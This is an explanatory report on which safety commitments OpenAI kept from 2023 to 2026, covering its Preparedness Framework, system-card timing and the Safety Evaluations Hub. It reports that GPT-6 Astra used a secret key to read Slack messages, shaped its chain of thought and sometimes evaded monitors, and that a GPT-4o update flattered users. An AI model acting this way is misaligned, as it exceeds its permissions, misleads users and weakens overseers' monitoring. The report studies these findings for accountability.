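# Safety commitments OpenAI kept, 2023 to 2026, and how far they offset its shortfalls

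## What OpenAI promised, and how to tell whether a promise was kept

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT. Since 2023 it has made public promises about how it will test its models for dangerous abilities, what it will publish about the results, and what protections it will put in place before a release. The promises were voluntary, and OpenAI wrote many of them itself. Critics have documented several that it broke or met late, and those cases are better known than the promises it kept. Because the wording changed over time, judging whether OpenAI kept a promise requires knowing exactly what it promised and when.

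### The promises in date order

In July 2023 the Biden administration published *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of eight voluntary commitments from OpenAI and other leading AI companies. The companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming", which means attacking their own systems to find weaknesses, and to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". They also promised to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, and work towards sharing safety information with governments and each other.

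Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and GPT-4 was listed as an example of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, almost every major OpenAI model since then is within scope, but if the frontier moves with each release, a model slightly weaker than a rival's best is not. The examples make the fixed date more likely, but the wording is ambiguous. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

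In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, OpenAI promised to rate its models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would rate each category before and after adding protections, and record the ratings in a table called the Scorecard. The central rule was that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." OpenAI could continue developing a model that still scored high with protections in place.

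Five months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including OpenAI signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to define the thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable". They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring its risks below those thresholds. OpenAI had published its framework before it signed, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

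In August 2024, OpenAI signed a memorandum on government testing with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the announcement by the institute's parent agency, NIST, described access to "major new models" both "prior to and following their public release". It did not define a major model or set a minimum testing period. The memorandum was not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

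On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced its rulebook with version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under this version, systems that reach the level now called High capability "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before OpenAI deploys them. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also said it would "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release".

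### How the framework works

Version 2 governs most of the cases that matter here, so its procedure is worth following from start to finish.

OpenAI first decides which abilities to track. An ability must be measurable, and OpenAI must see a plausible way it could lead to severe harm, defined as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, meaning out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three current Tracked Categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

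Each category has two thresholds. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical capability if it opens an unprecedented one. In the self-improvement category, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It is Critical if it can do AI research entirely on its own. One sign of that would be achieving a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

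For a model at the High level, OpenAI needs security controls during development and, in biology and cybersecurity, protections against misuse before external release. For a model at the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's stated rule is to "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI runs automated tests on its models, which it calls scalable evaluations. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The tests should use the model's strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after it is finished.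 If the automated results need support, the company can order "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or assessments by outside evaluators.

Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed it, or needs more study. It bases this decision on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not on test scores alone.

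A model that crosses a threshold also gets a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists each way the harm could occur, the protection against it, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. OpenAI considers the danger from a malicious user separately from that of a misaligned model, meaning one that causes the harm on its own. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections insufficient and propose other conditions.

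All of this is advice to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. It also appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. Under the procedure, only OpenAI's board of directors can overrule leadership, by reversing a decision or ordering a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership.

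*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, a paper from September 2025, relies largely on features like these to conclude that OpenAI requests but does not require evaluation of a small minority of AI risks, and that the chief executive may deploy even quite dangerous capabilities. This is hard to fault as a reading of what the document guarantees to outsiders, but it is a weaker reason to stop checking. OpenAI did write that models rated High must have safeguards before release, and one can still check whether they had them.

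A vaguer standard is a bigger obstacle to checking whether a promise was kept. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that "sufficiently minimize" is almost uninformative, since it would be the right standard for any dangerous ability at any level. He welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, which version 1 had covered in one sentence. Outsiders can usually confirm that safeguards existed and were tested, but much less often that they were enough, because OpenAI judges what is sufficient.

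### What version 2 changed

OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, explaining that they had played no operational part in its work. It also dropped version 1's release rule, under which it reran its capability tests on the protected model to see whether the score had fallen to medium. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. There is a case for this change, because a model that refuses a test question may still answer a cleverly disguised one. However, the new approach produces a judgement instead of a rating the public could read.

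OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. It argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions, and said it would instead rely on its usage policies and its investigations of influence operations. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing out that version 1 had described critical persuasion as a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. He also entered OpenAI's argument into the company's o3 model, and the response recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject of research. OpenAI did move nuclear and radiological risks to a list of Research Categories, which it promises to study further but for which it sets no High or Critical threshold.

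The most debated addition deals with competitors. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
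- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

The reasoning is that once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, OpenAI's restraint prevents less harm. The worry is a race in which each company's lapse excuses the next. The third condition slows such a race but doesn't stop it, because being "more protective" than a rival with almost no safeguards requires little. The public acknowledgement helps readers judge whether OpenAI kept its promise, because a silent adjustment would break the framework. However, the advisory group already considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to disclose that publicly.

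OpenAI also gave broader reasons for the rewrite. It said its models had until then been too weak to pose severe risks in the tracked areas, even without safeguards, but that this was about to change. It also said it was releasing models more often and needed tests it could run quickly.

### Scoring a promise its author can rewrite

Releasing a major model without a persuasion rating would have broken OpenAI's framework in March 2025 but not in May 2025, because the requirement had been removed by then. Judging a company only by the text in force at the time rewards it for deleting inconvenient commitments. But a company also shouldn't be punished for learning, which is what happens if it is held to its original text forever, and OpenAI itself called its 2023 thresholds speculative.

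One reasonable approach is to judge each release by the rules in force at the time, and each deletion by whether OpenAI announced and explained it. The Seoul signatories accepted nearly this standard. Their approaches "may evolve", but they must publish updates that include their reasons.

By that measure the 2025 rewrite did only moderately well. OpenAI published a change log with twelve entries, which cover the removal of persuasion and the lower priority given to safety drills, which version 1 had recommended at least yearly. The log has no entry for two other changes. In version 1, OpenAI promised new tests whenever a model's effective training compute more than doubled, and independent audits of the Scorecard evaluations. Version 2 has no compute trigger, and OpenAI now promises outside evaluation only if it deems this warranted and "when available and feasible". In version 1, OpenAI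 also promised to test versions of a model fine-tuned (given extra training) for a particular kind of misuse. Version 2 mentions such tuning mainly for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release, and the log describes the new testing approach as "more detail".

### Four questions for each case

We can judge whether OpenAI kept a promise by asking four questions. Did the company promise the act beforehand? Did it do everything it promised, on time? Can an outsider confirm that it did? Did the company give anything up to do it?

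A surprising number of OpenAI's safety measures don't count as kept promises, because OpenAI hadn't promised them beforehand. When it published its first framework in December 2023, it had made no public commitment to set capability thresholds, so the publication was good practice. The Seoul pledge made this an obligation five months later, but OpenAI had already met it. Good practice deserves credit, perhaps more than a kept promise does, but it is little evidence of whether a company keeps its word.

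New laws also make it harder to tell whether OpenAI is keeping a voluntary promise, because doing what it once volunteered to do is compliance if a law now requires it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Some promises are not yet due and can't be counted as kept or broken until there is a result to compare them with. In August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but gave no date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite under way. The following month,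 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said it was "working on a framework" for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk of a training run.

Timing is easier to judge for some promises than for others. A promise to publish findings "with" each frontier release means publishing them on the day or close to it. A promise of government access "prior to" release could be met with three months or an afternoon, though testers could do little in an afternoon. Completeness is also hard to judge, because version 2 lets OpenAI redact or summarise its disclosures where it considers this necessary.

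Outsiders can check some kinds of promise more easily than others. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on thirty indicators using only the companies' own publications. The paper acknowledges that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish such evidence, so a company could keep its word and still score badly. Anyone can confirm that OpenAI published a safety report, but unless someone outside the company took part in the tests it describes, readers have only OpenAI's account of them. A statement from a government or independent tester is therefore stronger evidence than further reporting by the company.

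Even basic facts about OpenAI's internal organization can be disputed. Version 1 assigned day-to-day testing to a dedicated Preparedness team. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Cost is the least exact of the four, but the most informative about motive. A company that cared only about its reputation would still publish test results that made its models look safe, but it would be slower to publish bad results, let outsiders attack a product before launch, or hold back a finished model while competitors sold theirs. Cost does not measure public benefit, since a disclosure that costs little can be very useful to other researchers and an expensive delay can achieve little. But a costly promise, if kept, is better evidence of what OpenAI will do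 the next time safety and revenue conflict.

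## Published risk scorecards and system cards

OpenAI's easiest promises to keep were those to publish test results, because it had to run the tests anyway. It usually publishes them in a system card, a document that describes how it tested a model, what it found and what protections it added. OpenAI released the card on launch day for most major models since May 2024. Two cards were late, one by almost three months, and GPT-4.1 came out without a card.

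### What OpenAI promised to publish, and when

In version 1 of the Preparedness Framework, which applied from December 2023 to April 2025, OpenAI promised to "maintain" a frequently updated Scorecard, its table of risk ratings. It did not explicitly promise to publish the Scorecard, and it set no deadline. Critics took publication to be part of the promise, which is the natural reading because the Scorecard had its own section in a public document, with a sample table.

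The White House commitments were clearer about publication. The companies agreed that their reports on significant new models would include the safety tests they had run, including tests for dangerous capabilities where disclosure was responsible. But the commitments didn't give a date either, so OpenAI could publish a card months after a launch without missing a written deadline.

In version 2, OpenAI was more specific. For "major deployments", it would publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations for each Tracked Category, its reasons for deploying the model, and any other decisive factors. If the model was beyond a High threshold, it would also describe the safeguards. OpenAI set the timing in its announcement of version 2, where it promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release".

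OpenAI kept a good deal of discretion. It gave o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but didn't define "frontier model" or "major deployment". When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decides. The Capabilities Report, which succeeded the Scorecard, is internal, and OpenAI promised to publish only information about its results.

### What GPT-4o's scorecard contained

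GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, is the best example of how version 1 worked in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) lists the model's ratings by category.

**OpenAI rated GPT-4o's cybersecurity risk as low.** It tested the model on 172 "capture the flag" challenges, hacking exercises in which the player looks for a piece of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. GPT-4o had standard hacking tools and could use them for up to 30 rounds per attempt. With ten attempts at each challenge, it solved 19% of the high-school-level challenges, none at college level and 1% at professional level.

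OpenAI rated GPT-4o's risk for biological threats as low. It had experts and novices answer questions about creating a biological threat, randomly assigning them help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. OpenAI designed the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced with dangerous pathogens, to cover each main stage from idea to release. On a separate automated test of practical laboratory knowledge, the model scored 69% when OpenAI counted its most common answer out of ten.

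OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium, but only just. It compared the model's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three cases out of twelve, which was enough for a medium rating under thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance. OpenAI also tested the voice version on more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. It rated voice as low risk because the model's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and its spoken conversations 65% as much as human ones.

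OpenAI rated GPT-4o low risk for model autonomy. The model completed some steps but failed all 100 trials of tasks meant to show whether it could copy itself or acquire resources, such as setting up another language model on a cloud server. It solved 19% of the 477 real software problems in a public benchmark.

GPT-4o was rated medium overall because a model's overall rating was the highest of its four category ratings. Version 1 of the Preparedness Framework allowed the release of models rated medium or lower after safeguards, and GPT-4o met that limit without them.

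The card's ratings came close to the promised Scorecard but did not match it exactly. The sample table in version 1 had separate columns for the risk before and after protections, while the card gives one rating per category. That matters little for a model that was releasable even before protections. More importantly, version 1 had a single category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the card's corresponding rating covers only biological ones.

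It is also hard to see how the results led to the ratings. In version 1, OpenAI defined medium cybersecurity risk by how much the model raises a human attacker's productivity, for example by more than halving the time key tasks take. The published test measured what GPT-4o could hack by itself. The biology rating is similarly unclear. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *GPT-4o System Card*, observed that the model clearly boosted users in that experiment, and OpenAI did not say in the text how large a boost would have meant a medium rating. The low ratings may well have been right, but readers had to trust OpenAI's judgement.

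### How often the card was on time

The table compares the release dates of thirteen major launches with the dates of their cards.

| Release | Release date | System card | Delay | Preparedness results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days | Yes |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | None | Yes |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 | None | Yes |
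| Operator | 23 January 2025 | 23 January 2025 | None | Yes |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | None | Yes |
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | None | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No card | – | No |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None | Yes |
| ChatGPT Agent | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | None | Yes |
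| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | None | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None | Yes |

OpenAI published a system card on launch day for ten of the thirteen launches in the table. Five of those ten came after April 2025, when it first promised to publish its findings with each frontier release, and no card in the table has been late since then. The table leaves out smaller updates and several models between GPT-5 and Astra. Some of these, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, also had cards.

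OpenAI published the o1 system card on time in December 2024, but critics faulted it because some of its results came from an earlier version of the model than the one OpenAI released.

### The three disputed releases

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it said only that the model did not score above medium in any category. Archived copies of the launch page show that OpenAI added a "Risk Scorecard" section between 24 and 26 July 2024, with a single overall rating of medium. The section was dated 8 May, five days before the launch. Readers couldn't see the rating for each category, or any of the tests, until OpenAI published the system card on 8 August.

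The delay is partly defensible because much of the card is about GPT-4o's ability to hold spoken conversations, which OpenAI released later than the text version and outside testers were still working on in late June. However, OpenAI wrote in the card that it had run a final round of Preparedness tests before the launch. It reportedly rushed those tests, but it must have had results for the text model in May and could have published them then, adding the voice results later. In the card's introduction, OpenAI described the publication as consistent with its White House commitments and did not mention the delay.

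Deep Research is an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI released it to subscribers on its most expensive plan on 2 February 2025, and published its system card 23 days later, when it extended access to cheaper plans. On 7 February, when subscribers had been using Deep Research for five days without a card, OpenAI (2025) listed "transparent reporting" among the ways it was advancing safety in an update on its voluntary commitments. OpenAI may have seen the first stage as a limited trial, and a delay of three weeks is much less serious than one of three months. But in the two weeks before the release, it had published cards for Operator and o3-mini on the day each launched, so it was clearly able to.

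OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The next day, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so it would not get its own card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI had nonetheless presented the model as an improvement, particularly at programming. In its launch post, OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred websites made by GPT-4.1 to those made by GPT-4o 80% of the time.

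Whether this broke a promise depends on what "frontier" means. OpenAI already sold o1, which was stronger on many reasoning tasks, so GPT-4.1 was arguably behind the frontier of April 2025. But if the White House commitments define the frontier as of July 2023, as their wording suggests, GPT-4.1 was within scope and should have had a report. OpenAI did not promise to publish "with each frontier model release" until 15 April, one day after the launch, so that promise doesn't resolve the question.

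The following month, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said GPT-4.1's safety considerations were substantial but different from those of a frontier model. That may justify a shorter report, but it is a weaker reason for having none, especially since OpenAI decides which models count as frontier. The company did publish some test results through its new Safety Evaluations Hub.

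### What changed when the lower ratings went

Under version 1, readers could see risk ratings rise without understanding the tests. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion only. It then rated o1-preview medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as well, o3-mini for autonomy, and the model behind Deep Research for cybersecurity. In nine months, OpenAI had rated at least one model medium in each of the four categories.

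Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework ended the separate ratings for risk levels below High. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the new rules, OpenAI said only that neither model had reached the High threshold in any of the three Tracked Categories. A model just short of High now gets the same description as one nowhere near it. OpenAI still reports the individual tests, but readers have to work through them to see how close a model came.

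The practical loss is smaller than it looks, because a medium rating never required OpenAI to do anything. Stein-Perlman had already complained that the medium thresholds didn't matter at all, while the high ones were alarmingly high. But the ratings were useful as a warning. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, so it no longer had to publish a result for the one category in which GPT-4o had scored above low.

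In return, version 2 requires more explanation when a model crosses a threshold. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, as it had ChatGPT Agent. It called the rating precautionary and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A one-word rating would have left out this uncertainty.

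OpenAI now keeps its system cards on a dedicated website, *Deployment safety*. The site has cards for OpenAI's main models and for specialised systems such as an image generator, a classifier for images of child sexual abuse, and GPT-6 Cyber. When OpenAI updates a model, it often publishes an addendum instead of a new card, as it did for GPT-6.1 Terra. Older cards remain available with a notice that the system is no longer in production.

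The site is convenient, but not all its dates are accurate. It dates the o3 and o4-mini card to 1 March 2024, more than a year before OpenAI published the version of the framework used in the card.

### From GPT-4o to Astra

OpenAI's early system card for GPT-4o included unflattering findings. The model had occasionally imitated a user's voice without being asked, and background noise or interruptions could weaken its safety behaviour. Some early testers also used language suggesting an emotional connection with the model. But the dangerous-capability results took up only a few pages, and the research organisations METR and Apollo Research carried out their outside assessments after the model's text version was public.

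OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains far more, including a test on 54,218 real coding tasks from the company's staff. OpenAI replayed the last step of each task with Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used an automated monitor to look for misaligned behaviour. The monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI described four of Astra's cases, including one in which the model took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. It also disclosed that Astra triggered more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

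Its most unfavourable finding is about monitoring. OpenAI checks models like Astra for misbehaviour by reading their chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning they write before answering. It found that Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's, and that Astra was much better at controlling what it wrote there. When told to reason in a particular way, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time in reasoning of medium length, against 16.1% for Sol. A model with this ability might be able to hide its intentions. In other tests, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try.

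OpenAI listed this among the seven points in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day. It said it released Astra anyway because the model broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

Readers can use the card to question that reason. Apollo Research tested Astra for three days and found that it often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. Given the short testing period and these mentions, Apollo thought the low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI published that opinion, along with UK AISI's finding that Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside its assigned task. OpenAI had also checked whether suspicion of being tested explained the results of its own coding simulation. When it excluded tasks where either model showed signs of suspecting a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags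 than the other model. This is evidence in OpenAI's favour, though a model could also suspect a test without writing it down.

The card for Astra also has a dated change log. On 22 September OpenAI recorded that it had corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because of a setup error. In an earlier entry, it said it had removed a chart to reduce confusion, but readers of the current version cannot judge whether the chart was confusing. Still, the dated log is a clear improvement on the backdated scorecard of July 2024.

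### What a reader can check

Anyone can confirm that a card exists, whether it covers the promised categories, and usually when it came out. Readers can also check some of the reasoning. For example, the drop from 73 flags to 34 in the Astra simulation matches the 53% reduction that OpenAI reported. Outsiders can rerun public benchmarks on the released model.

They can't do the same for most of the tests that matter under the Preparedness Framework. The coding simulation used private conversations between OpenAI's staff and its models. The tests of Astra's reasoning require access to the raw chain of thought, which even Apollo did not have for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave the pass rates of its biology experiment only as a chart in GPT-4o's card. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since publishing questions about biological weapons would be dangerous, and publishing any test makes it easier for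 later models to learn the answers.

In August 2024 an OpenAI spokesperson said that an internal team had created the Preparedness evaluations for GPT-4o, according to The Verge's *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model is ‘medium’ risk*. In version 1, OpenAI had promised that independent auditors would reproduce its findings or review its methods. METR and Apollo instead ran their own tests, which are valuable but don't show whether OpenAI's tests were sound.

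Critics got some of what they asked for. Stein-Perlman had complained that OpenAI had not published a scorecard or test results for GPT-4o, and he welcomed the system card when it included both. He also wanted OpenAI to share its hacking challenges, or a small random sample of them, as Google DeepMind had done, but the card gave only their number, type and difficulty. He wanted outside testing to happen before release rather than after it, and OpenAI has since given several outside organisations early versions of o3 and given Apollo a near-final version of Astra.

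### How much credit the cards deserve

Since April 2025 the cards easily pass the first of the four questions, because OpenAI had said in advance what it would publish and when. They also do well on timing. Before then, OpenAI's promise was vaguer and its performance was worse. It eventually delivered most of what it had promised for GPT-4o, and it probably broke its White House commitment for GPT-4.1. Outsiders can seldom confirm the results a card reports, although they can be certain that it was published.

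The cards are weak evidence that OpenAI made sacrifices for safety. Writing one takes staff time, but a company that wants to look responsible has its own reasons to do it. Unwelcome disclosures are stronger evidence, because a competitor or a journalist can quote them against the company. In GPT-5's card, OpenAI reported that the faster version of the model did worse than GPT-4o at refusing some requests for threatening hate speech, and worse at putting OpenAI's instructions ahead of a user's. Astra's reduced monitorability is another such disclosure.

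Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has also required developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. OpenAI published the cards for o3, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 on time without that obligation. The cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra were also on time, but the requirement applied to them, so their punctuality is partly legal compliance. OpenAI still included much more in Astra's card than a basic report would need.

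## The public Safety Evaluations Hub

A system card describes a model at launch, but OpenAI often changes its models afterwards. On 14 May 2025 it opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page where readers could compare its models' scores on the same safety tests and, in theory, follow them over time. OpenAI revised the page at least once, but it is much harder to tell whether it did so as often as it had promised. By mid-2026 it was directing readers to a different site.

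### The update that flattered users

OpenAI launched the hub less than three weeks after an embarrassing update to ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out a version of GPT-4o that was more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when it should have disagreed with them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

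The cause lay in how OpenAI trains its models. It rates a model's answers using several reward signals, then adjusts the model to produce more of the highly rated ones. For the April update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

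OpenAI's tests missed the update's sycophancy. The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat bad behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as a reason to block a launch. It also promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

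The hub followed twelve days later, and OpenAI described it as part of an effort to "communicate more proactively about safety". The company was also under pressure. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*, reported the launch alongside complaints about rushed tests and missing safety reports. OpenAI also faced a dispute over its o1 model. According to NBC Miami's *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and ‘illicit advice’*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had tested near-final versions of o1 and that the later changes were too small to require new tests. He conceded that OpenAI had missed a chance to explain the difference more clearly.

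The hub had no test for sycophancy, so nobody could have used it to spot the problem OpenAI had just had. The company published sycophancy scores three months later, in GPT-5's system card. On a test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early trials with real users, the fast version gave sycophantic answers less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These results are good evidence that OpenAI had started testing for sycophancy, as it said it would, but they don't show whether a bad score would have stopped the release.

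### Four families of tests

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) covered only text conversations. The table gives the range of scores across models at launch, as eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is ‘Making AI Models More Secure’* (2025) reported them. A score of 1 means 100%, and higher scores are better except for hallucination rates.

| Family | What OpenAI measured | Scores at launch |
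|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Avoiding unsafe answers to harmful requests | 0.99 for most models |
| Harmful content | Complying with harmless requests | 0.65–0.80 |
| Jailbreaks | Resisting attacks from StrongReject, an academic benchmark | 0.23–0.85 |
| Jailbreaks | Resisting attacks collected from human red-teamers | 0.90–1.00 |
| Hallucinations | SimpleQA, short factual questions: accuracy | 0.09–0.59 |
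| Hallucinations | SimpleQA: hallucination rate | 0.41–0.86 |
| Hallucinations | PersonQA, questions about people: accuracy | 0.17–0.70 |
| Hallucinations | PersonQA: hallucination rate | 0.13–0.52 |
| Instruction hierarchy | Following system messages over user messages | 0.50–0.85 |
| Instruction hierarchy | Following developer messages over user messages | 0.15–0.77 |
| Instruction hierarchy | Following system messages over developer messages | 0.55–0.93 |

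To test for harmful content, OpenAI used an automated grader to check each answer against its policies. The tests included harmless requests because otherwise a useless model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. OpenAI also had a harder set of "challenge" tests.

OpenAI teaches its models an instruction hierarchy, which puts system messages first, then messages from the developer who built the application, then the user's messages. In one test, the model has instructions to tutor a student in maths without giving away the answer, and the user tries to trick the model into revealing it. To pass, the model must follow the highest-priority message.

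OpenAI scored the StrongReject jailbreak benchmark with a deliberately harsh measure, which counts only the most effective tenth of the attack techniques for each prompt. eWEEK concluded from the hub's jailbreak scores that OpenAI's models were generally robust against manual attacks but still vulnerable to automated ones. At least some of the gap between the two results may come from the scoring.

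In GPT-5's card, OpenAI reported StrongReject results as simply the share of answers that were not unsafe, and GPT-4o scored between 0.937 and 0.981 depending on the type of content. Three months earlier, no model on the hub, including versions of GPT-4o, had scored above 0.85. OpenAI may have tested a newer version in August, but the change of measure more likely explains most of the difference. Someone who compared the scores without reading the definitions would think the model had become much safer.

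### Reading a hallucination score

SimpleQA is the best test for a worked example. It has about 4,000 questions, which the models answered without searching the web. The hallucination rate is the share of questions they answered incorrectly. Accuracy and the hallucination rate can add up to less than 1, because a model can also decline to answer.

In GPT-5's card, OpenAI gave o4-mini an accuracy of 0.24 and a hallucination rate of 0.75. Its successor, the small reasoning version of GPT-5, had an accuracy of 0.22 and a hallucination rate of 0.26. On 4,000 questions, that means:

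- o4-mini got 960 right and 3,000 wrong, and declined 40.
- The newer model got 880 right and 1,040 wrong, and declined 2,080.

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers as the older one, though its overall accuracy was slightly lower. When it did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older model. That makes it more trustworthy for most purposes, although users would often have to look elsewhere for an answer.

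### Did OpenAI keep the page up to date?

At launch, OpenAI wrote that it would "update the hub periodically" and share results "on an ongoing basis". It also said it intended to update the page with "major model updates", according to Wiggers and to Investing.com's *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025). The word "periodically" commits the company to very little. The statement about major updates can in principle be checked, because major updates such as GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra should have appeared on the page.

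The hub started well, giving readers some safety results for GPT-4.1, which had no system card. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* listed GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 among the models on the hub.

OpenAI also appears to have substantially revised the hub at least once. By February 2026, a tutorial called *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub* described the page as including a newer variant of SimpleQA and Production Benchmarks, a set of long conversations resembling real use. Neither was part of the hub at launch. OpenAI first used Production Benchmarks with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, so it must have revised the hub between then and February. The tutorial doesn't list the models on the page or date any changes.

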